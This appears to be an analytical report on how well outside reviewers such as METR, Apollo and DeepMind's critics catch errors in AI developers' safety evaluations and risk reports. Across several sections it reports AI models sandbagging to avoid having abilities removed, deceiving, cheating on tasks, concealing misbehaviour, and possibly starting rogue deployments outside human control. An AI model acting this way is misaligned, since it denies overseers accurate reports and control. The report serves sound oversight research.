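This case fails the four-part test for whether outsiders caught what insiders missed, even if METR did find the fault. The fault was in the developer's work, and the repair is good evidence that it was real. But the sources don't show that an outsider raised it first, and OpenAI's own work was still under way.

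There is better evidence that reviewers prompted two other changes. OpenAI says that after receiving the recommendations, it replaced a virology test with the latest version and added TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in procedures that were not available online. To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI gathered more than 100 procedures from scientists, kept 52 and had 12 experts answer questions about them. That is a lot to do in 14 business days, so OpenAI may have started before the reviewers suggested the test. Both changes improved the evidence, but they also came before internal review was complete.

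### The missing criteria for High capability

METR wanted OpenAI to say which results would make it classify a model as High, and why. Without such criteria, readers can't tell what a score implies. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, for instance, none of the models beat 80%, the score that experts would get by choosing their most common answer to each question, but all beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual experts. A developer could describe the same results as below or above expert level, depending on which comparison it chose.

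OpenAI's documents are also inconsistent about the expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA. The model card describes it as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th-percentile score. Both could be right, but OpenAI had accepted a recommendation to explain how it calculated expert scores. The difference doesn't affect the result here, because every model also scored below the median expert's 42%.

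After the paper came out, METR raised the question of criteria again. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them. OpenAI's model card still lists the request as implemented. This is probably why METR says OpenAI counted nine of its 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table has eight.

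Readers can't compare the published paper with the draft METR first saw. METR had described differences between the two on this point, but OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. Still, the removed passage might have shown what OpenAI had done about the one urgent request still in dispute.

METR suggests that developers could share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. While the thresholds stay secret, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set them in advance or whether they were sensible.

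METR's criticism is reasonable, but the problem it describes doesn't count as a confirmed error, because OpenAI has not accepted that its criteria were inadequate and no later evidence has settled the matter.

### The recommendations OpenAI declined

According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers submitted 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. These totals are hard to match to METR's figures. METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent, which would leave only five recommendations but six urgent ones from SecureBio and Kang. OpenAI may have merged similar recommendations, and another reviewer may have called something urgent that METR hadn't.

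OpenAI published reasons for declining the three urgent recommendations that it didn't adopt:

1. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one on every test. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
2. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model was High, because the test was an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. OpenAI replied that the test measured something the others did not, and that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release.
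3. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless substitute questions, so the comparison would reveal little about truly harmful ones.

The first reason has some experimental support. Wallace and colleagues tried extra methods in hacking tests, including having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none raised scores by more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that more elaborate software and larger training sets might have drawn out more ability, so these results don't rule out weak elicitation.

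Dropping ProtocolQA could have had larger consequences, because it was the only one of the original four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Without it, OpenAI would have had to rely on the new TroubleshootingBench, where o3 also fell short, or explain why beating experts on all the remaining original tests did not qualify o3 as High. OpenAI had a substantive reason to keep ProtocolQA, but by calling broader changes out of scope, it avoided the question of whether its criteria were right.

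None of these three is among METR's six urgent requests. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for each recommendation it declined, but the model card omits the reasons for declining the less urgent recommendations. According to METR's table, OpenAI did not implement four of its six proposals for additional tests. METR does not describe those proposals, so readers can't judge whether the tests would have exposed an important gap.

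### Comparing gpt-oss with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would give people noticeably more dangerous biological abilities than existing open models already did. To help answer this, SecureBio tested the model as well as reviewing the method. It found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison, but worse than o3. On SecureBio's automated tests, gpt-oss scored on average about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with web search.

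Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before OpenAI had finished. OpenAI tested them itself, found that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio's result had been less reassuring because the available competitors had since changed, not because either organisation had made a mistake.

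OpenAI did not retrain the other companies' models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This tends to make gpt-oss look more dangerous in the comparison. SecureBio's tests added new evidence but did not correct an error in OpenAI's work.

An outside organisation could keep such comparisons up to date for all developers. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind.

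These results couldn't affect the decisions to release GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were already public, but they could help the next developer estimate what attackers can already download. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In other British hacking tests, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the results probably understate what both groups of models can do.

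### Independent tests of GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 independently rather than reviewing methodology. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to read the model's written reasoning during the tests. This helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it revealed many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading.

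METR concluded that GPT-5 and small improvements on it were unlikely to pose serious risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves and operating outside human control. It later evaluated one such improvement, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated its time horizon at two hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to just under six hours. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR considered this result in line with the existing trend and judged the new model a low-risk improvement.

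These findings added new evidence but did not correct OpenAI's. The cheating that METR detected could have distorted METR's scores, but METR did not show that cheating had distorted OpenAI's. Independent testing often has this limitation. Suppose an outside tester gave the model in the invented biology example different questions and it scored 55%. That would cast doubt on the developer's 42%, but the developer could reply that the new questions were easier.

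Apollo Research also tested GPT-5 before release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model behaved deceptively in some tests, though less often than o3. In some cases it deliberately did badly to avoid having its abilities removed. This does not necessarily contradict METR's judgement, because the two organisations tested different situations. Apollo found that the goals in the system prompt significantly affected deceptive behaviour, so a model might underperform in one of Apollo's scenarios and still perform as well as it can on METR's tasks.

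Apollo gave OpenAI evidence to include in its report, rather than finding an error in a report that OpenAI had already checked. Apollo's work also shows why one outside test can't settle a general question such as whether a model underperforms on purpose.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a reliable measurement. OpenAI had given METR access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's full written reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and a day.

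The model often took advantage of faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
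| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, which suggests a time horizon below 20 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 80%. If it excludes the four cheating attempts, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. Either of those last two rates would put the time horizon above 20 hours.

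Excluding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Those attempts don't show whether the model could have done the tasks honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An error in those scores could affect both organisations' judgement, so METR's conclusion, which may well be right, was less independent than its testing.

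OpenAI's employees had found some of the most important evidence by monitoring the model's use inside the company. They found cases in which it had misbehaved and concealed it, and OpenAI told METR about them. METR was reassured that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, and thought more serious misbehaviour would probably come to light too. But it warned that future models that appear to behave much better may only have learned to avoid detection. It says outsiders can't settle that through ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

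METR published all three figures, which kept the standard estimate of 11.3 hours from looking more certain than it was. The figures are useful evidence about the limits of the test, but METR identified no error in OpenAI's evaluation report. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, and METR says this did not change METR's conclusions.

### The *Frontier Risk Report*

For its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March 2026. It looked at the models before many of the usual release tests would begin. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

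METR asked whether a group of these agents could start operating without people's knowledge or permission, which it calls a rogue deployment. It considered separately whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It drew on its own tests, information from the companies and earlier publications. It also used an exercise that an Anthropic employee had started as a separate project, in which people working inside the company tested its defences.

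METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly resistant to efforts to detect or stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. It lists a second assessment covering August to October 2026.

An ordinary review of an evaluation report might miss this danger. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before it writes a system card, and a review that starts shortly before release is too late to affect that use. METR's assessment was therefore valuable even though it did not correct a particular report. The public version does not compare METR's findings with each company's earlier conclusions, so we can't tell whether any company learned of a danger its own staff had missed.

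METR also wrote private reports for the four companies, and may have identified specific errors there. Any company could have withdrawn from the project without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of a criticism in the public report is therefore weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

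## What outside reviews of published risk reports have found

The best-documented outside reviews of developers' full risk arguments cover models that people were already using. METR reviewed three reports by Anthropic, and Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reviews show what outsiders can find in an argument, but not whether they can find it in time to affect a release. None of the reviewers repeated the developer's tests, so they were better able to find weak reasoning than a wrong answer in a test's marking guide.

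### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6. In May it published a review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development.

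METR grades each objection by how much it matters to the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue makes some claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
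| Period of review | August 20 to October 28 | February 11 to March 4 | March 6 to April 27 |
| Issues before revision | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Issues after revision | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| METR's view of the overall risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |

METR found no critical issues in any of the three and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. METR added new issues during the 2025 review, so Anthropic must have dealt with more issues than the difference between the before and after totals. In May 2026, METR removed issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, not because Anthropic had already done so.

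The totals also don't show how Anthropic dealt with an objection. A developer can satisfy a reviewer by adding evidence, weakening a claim or deleting a sentence. In March, for example, METR objected to Anthropic's assumption that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR said earlier stages could also produce them. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals. The revision improved the argument but didn't change METR's view of the overall risk.

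Most of METR's objections were about reasoning. Of the 23 issues in its first March review, 20 concerned whether the analysis supported a claim, and three concerned missing or unclear information. In a typical example from 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, partly on the grounds that users could trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that this was very weak evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

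### An answer that Anthropic corrected

For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody at the company had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. Another was that Anthropic had not held back anything that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous abilities.

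METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read its answers, and then to let METR interview employees who hadn't read them. Someone who knew that an answer was wrong would have had two chances to contradict it. METR managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't know everything on the checklist.

The checklist did lead to a correction. METR asked whether training had put any pressure on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic relied on partly to judge the model's intentions. That reasoning is weaker evidence if training has taught the model which thoughts look acceptable. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

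This is a better example of an outsider catching an error than anything in the gpt-oss review, because Anthropic made the mistake, METR's question prompted the investigation, and Anthropic confirmed the result. But Anthropic's internal review was still a draft when METR began work, so its own staff might have found the mistake before finishing it.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic published its internal review of the 2025 report alongside METR's. The reviewers were from its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the Anthropic team explains that the reviewers had all the information that the report's writers had, checked the facts, and analyzed many of the results themselves. Like METR, they agreed with the report's conclusion.

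METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's claims, such as its estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. On questions like this, an insider who can redo the calculation has a clear advantage over an outsider who can only ask how someone did it.

Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern. The company says that writing the report and working with both teams led it to substantially revise its threat models and supported changes to how it trains models. It doesn't say which changes came from METR, so this is good evidence that review was useful but weak evidence that outside review added something.

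The stakes were also low. Anthropic (2025) describes the report as a pilot that its policy did not yet require. The company stopped collecting evidence on August 20, finished the text on October 26, and said much less about models newer than Opus 4. A company that needed the report for a release decision would have been under more pressure to finish quickly.

Internal and outside objections are harder to compare for 2026. METR saw drafts or copies of Anthropic's internal reviews that year, but it didn't say in its own reviews which of its objections Anthropic's staff had already raised.

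### Private answers about Opus 4.6

The March 2026 review was quicker. METR received the draft report on February 11 and sent back a draft of its review two weeks later. METR sometimes withdrew an objection because of Anthropic's replies to its questions.

For example, Anthropic had used an AI system to scan the model's training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. METR initially called the inadequate information about this scan a significant issue. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing to suggest they were more worrying than the rest. METR reduced the issue to a minor one, and it dropped three other minor objections after private explanations. A reviewer with only the published text would probably have kept all four, so access to unpublished information can make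 a review fairer to the developer as well as more likely to find errors.

Anthropic had reported that, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 did so much better than earlier models. In another reply, Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. These problems made the model look more dangerous than it was, and Anthropic's staff already knew about them. METR became slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

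Anthropic's 2025 report listed, among the assumptions its conclusion depended on, that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Such a company might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR also noticed that the 2026 report omitted this assumption, and asked Anthropic to restore it. METR was still asking after Anthropic's revision of March 3. Having reviewed both reports probably made the omission easier for METR to spot, although anyone could have compared the published lists.

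METR disagreed mainly about the tests of whether the model had harmful goals. It thought the model might recognise the scenarios as artificial, so that good behaviour in them would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and ways of detecting cheating for the two models.

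METR agreed that publishing the five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report would harm the company somewhat and do little to help readers understand the risk. It thought some of the information in one passage could be published with little harm, and it corrected Anthropic's reason for leaving out another. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR made only one minor change when Anthropic checked it, which was to reveal less about how training had changed between models.

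### A survey of 16 employees

The error METR documented most clearly was in a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on their opinions to rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer rule much out.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic staff then contacted those five by direct message to clarify their answers. Anthropic later said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about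 the model on reflection. It also said that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. It objected only that Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated the result, and that the messages might have pressured people to change their minds. It called this a minor issue, but added that without a fuller description of the messages, it was very uncertain how much they had mattered.

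For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up. One of the five had never directly answered the question and, according to Anthropic, "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and called this a significant issue.

| | Likely or already possible | Under 50% | No direct answer |
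|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| As Anthropic reported them after the follow-up | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| As METR corrected them | 0 | 15 | 1 |

Anthropic may have been right about what this employee meant, but misunderstanding a question is not the same as answering no to it. A reader of the original report would have thought that all 16 had answered no.

### What METR needed in order to notice

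METR had already reviewed the same survey in March and repeated Anthropic's mistake. It could communicate privately with Anthropic's staff, but it did not have an account of what each of the five people had said after the follow-up. Even a skilled outside reviewer can therefore repeat a developer's error when they have only the developer's summary, and readers may trust the mistaken claim more because an independent organisation has reviewed it.

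Comparing the two reviews doesn't isolate the effect of access. The May review took seven weeks instead of three and concentrated on one section, so METR had more time for the survey as well as more material. Even in May, METR saw only summaries of the messages. It could spot the missing answer because Anthropic told it about the employee. If the summary had left out the employee, METR would have needed the messages themselves to spot it.

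This case comes closest to showing that an outsider caught an error insiders had missed. Anthropic made the error, published it in the report, and supplied the facts that confirmed it. However, METR doesn't say whether Anthropic's internal reviewers had also noticed the error, and METR was still waiting for the company to correct the text when it finished its review.

Anyone with the right documents could also have found the error easily, without technical expertise, by comparing the sentence in the report with the employees' replies. Someone at Anthropic had exchanged messages with the five employees and presumably knew that one had not answered. The trials of checklists at medical journals suggest assigning this comparison to one person rather than hoping that a general reviewer will make it.

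### Problems with the survey itself

Correcting the count made little difference, because the survey was weak evidence even with the right numbers. METR thought the lowest available answer, "unlikely", was a serious flaw because it covered too wide a range of probabilities. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have chosen "unlikely", just as they would have if they had put the chance at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

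The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached "ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's policy that requires stronger safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor issue and recommended making it more neutral.

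Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied greater danger. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question, Anthropic would not have found out. The hypothetical biology developer made the same mistake by looking only for faults that had raised the model's score. METR saw no sign that staff had pressed the five hard, but selective checking can bias a result even when every conversation is fair. Anthropic could have avoided this risk by asking all 16 people to confirm what they meant.

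Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17% of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20. METR called the sample size a minor issue. It was more worried about whether people can judge such things at all, because its earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people estimate these effects accurately. It was especially doubtful about employees who hadn't spent much time with the model, and asked Anthropic to report how much access each respondent had.

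Even a perfect survey on this question would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic assumed that a model would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or hacking, so it treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR had not investigated it deeply because it lacked expertise in those fields. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. A model might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic could then truthfully report that the model had not replaced its researchers but miss a large part of the danger.

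### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research because of later evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. The absence of critical issues is therefore less reassuring than it looks. METR's grades depend on whether the conclusion seems right for any reason, so the same weak survey could be graded "critical" before release and "significant" in May.

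Months of harmless public use are good evidence that a model was safe to release, but nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release it. This is the main obstacle to applying these results to review before release. The March review had the same limitation. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would have needed better tests or more willingness to say that the case was unproven.

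METR's agreement also did not cover the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which it had not reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a related problem that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A review of the two sections might not have uncovered this, especially if the reviewers had asked only about the text, but a favourable review of one section is not a check on the others.

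### Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues had much less contact with the developer. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the six reviewers started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers relied on published documents.

DeepMind claims that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of itself and its circumstances. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The argument fails if a model could cause severe harm without having both, or if the tests don't show that one is missing.

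The reviewers used a method from safety engineering called Assurance 2.0. They broke the case into claims, the arguments connecting them, and the supporting evidence, then looked for "defeaters", specific reasons a step might fail. Two reviewers checked the logic of every step, each taking one of the two parts and then criticising the other's work. Others looked for ways the model could cause harm, read the research DeepMind had cited, and wrote three counter-arguments.

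### First impressions and structured analysis

Before the structured analysis, each team member had read the safety case alone and written down any doubts. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues compare these notes with the final results. The combined notes already contained many of the later findings, and the readers could already tell that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering noticed more.

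When the team returned to the notes at the end, it found four significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed:

1. DeepMind considered whether the model was able to scheme, but not how likely it was to try.
2. It treated this ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part.
3. A model may need little stealth if the people monitoring it do so badly.
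4. DeepMind presented the case as an argument about the model's inability, but also relied on human oversight, which belongs to a different kind of argument.

This complicates the team's claim that its structured method let it find important problems. The method seems to have been more useful for working out and supporting objections than for thinking of them. For example, DeepMind cited two papers as evidence that experts agree a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. A reader with only a day would probably have trusted the citations, but the reviewers read the papers and concluded that they supported only a weaker claim, that such awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

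The comparison is limited because the same six people did both stages, and nobody counted the findings or checked which were correct. The team had also studied the method the week before the first reading, so the early notes don't show what people would notice without it. Still, the comparison suggests an inexpensive way to begin a review. An organiser could ask several experienced people to read a report separately for a day, combine their doubts, and send the developer the most serious ones before paying for months of analysis.

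Barrett and colleagues say that closer contact with DeepMind might have allowed them to reject the safety case on grounds they found very early, and to ask for the missing information before going further. Instead they spent part of their time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system and a list of the ways it could cause harm. METR, by contrast, could put such questions to Anthropic directly.

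### An unsupported premise and limited tests

DeepMind claimed that ordinary oversight keeps people from causing severe harm, and it labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short comparison with human employees. They concluded that DeepMind had not established its premise about stealth.

Besides the CrowdStrike outage, the reviewers cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed faulty software in August 2012 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This is a weaker example than CrowdStrike because the loss was below the $1 billion minimum for financial losses in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which they wrote because DeepMind had not provided one. Both cases were accidents. They cast doubt on DeepMind's claim by showing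 that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, but they don't show how often someone could do this deliberately.

The reviewers also concluded that DeepMind's test results supported a narrower claim than DeepMind made. They asked how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability would fail a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 40% of the time because the tests don't resemble its real work. The model without the ability is then about 2.4 times as likely to fail. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a failure, become about 70% confident that the ability is missing, which is far from enough to rule out severe harm.

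Barrett and colleagues did not publish figures like these, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The support was weak partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could. The model might also have tools or accumulated information in real use that it didn't have in the tests.

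The two people who weighed the evidence this way found it valuable to do but found the results "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if a team has time.

### DeepMind's response

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Barrett and colleagues invited it to comment on a draft, but they don't mention any comments or changes in the main text of their paper. Their objections are well argued, and anyone who reads the safety case can see that it doesn't define severe harm. But DeepMind has not conceded that its premise was wrong, and no later event has settled the question. By the standard applied to METR's criticisms, most of the findings are expert disagreements rather than confirmed errors.

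Some of the criticisms also depend on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it as though DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, although they couldn't tell whether it had. If DeepMind relied on the document to justify using a model across Google, it should have described the system, its users and the oversight in detail, but researchers publishing it to try out a new kind of argument had less reason to. DeepMind could resolve much of this uncertainty by saying whether it relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing its tests and for stating its argument unusually clearly, and they think the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

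## Errors missed by everyone, and how to measure what review misses

METR listed 23 issues in its first review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If the report had 25 such issues, METR found nearly all of them, but if it had 100, METR missed most. We can't tell from the list which is true, because it contains only what METR noticed.

Some errors were found long after both the people who built a test and the outsiders who used it had missed them. These errors show what kinds of mistake people miss. To estimate how many they miss, researchers have to compare separate lists of errors or plant errors themselves.

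### Faulty questions in well-known tests

In 2026, auditors found faults in a large share of the questions in three widely used benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers separately check each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then discarded the flawed ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to do such work unaided was a key part of one risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, so a fault in the benchmark could affect a safety decision.

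By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the test was at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most often, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that was not in the problem description, such as a particular function name.

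OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a blogger published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the benchmark. In many of them, the checks barely tested what the problem asked for, and in one they required a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company later did its own audit of the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation.

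The third benchmark, FrontierMath, contains very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed it with funding from OpenAI, reviewed the problems with AI assistance and then carried out a human review. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| Benchmark | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Share with faults |
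|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 of 731 public problems, chosen by an automated filter | About 30% of the 731 (estimate) |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |

Many of these faults made models look less capable than they were. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that FrontierMath scores rose after the corrections, although models' rankings stayed much the same. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such faults would make a model look safer than it is.

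They are also hard to notice when models do badly, because a question with a wrong answer in the marking guide looks like a hard question. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified only when the best models were solving about 80% of it. The model in the invented biology test got 116 of the 200 questions wrong, so the 20 faulty ones would not stand out.

Auditors who check only the questions that models fail will miss faults that raise scores. OpenAI found some of these separately. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the solutions in training. A random sample would avoid this bias. If the invented developer had asked an independent virologist to check 20 randomly chosen questions out of its 200, the sample would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones.

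### An evaluator's own mistake

METR corrected its time horizons on March 3, 2026. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow.

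Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person two hours. Its time horizon would be eight hours with a slope of 1 in METR's formula, and about 6.3 hours with a steeper slope of 1.2. In practice, removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so any outsider could have found the mistake. METR doesn't say who found it. In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, outsiders were already testing other versions of the calculation, but there is no sign that they noticed the penalty. Publishing code and data therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will find an error quickly.

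METR acknowledges that one clear mistake raises the question of whether there are others. It tried other reasonable methods, and most of them gave lower time horizons for recent models, though still within its very wide confidence intervals. Leaving out the tasks whose solutions are public made the largest difference, lowering the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to about seven.

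The mistake made models look more capable, so it probably didn't hide a danger. But METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6. A mistake that made models look less capable could have led both organisations to underestimate the same risk.

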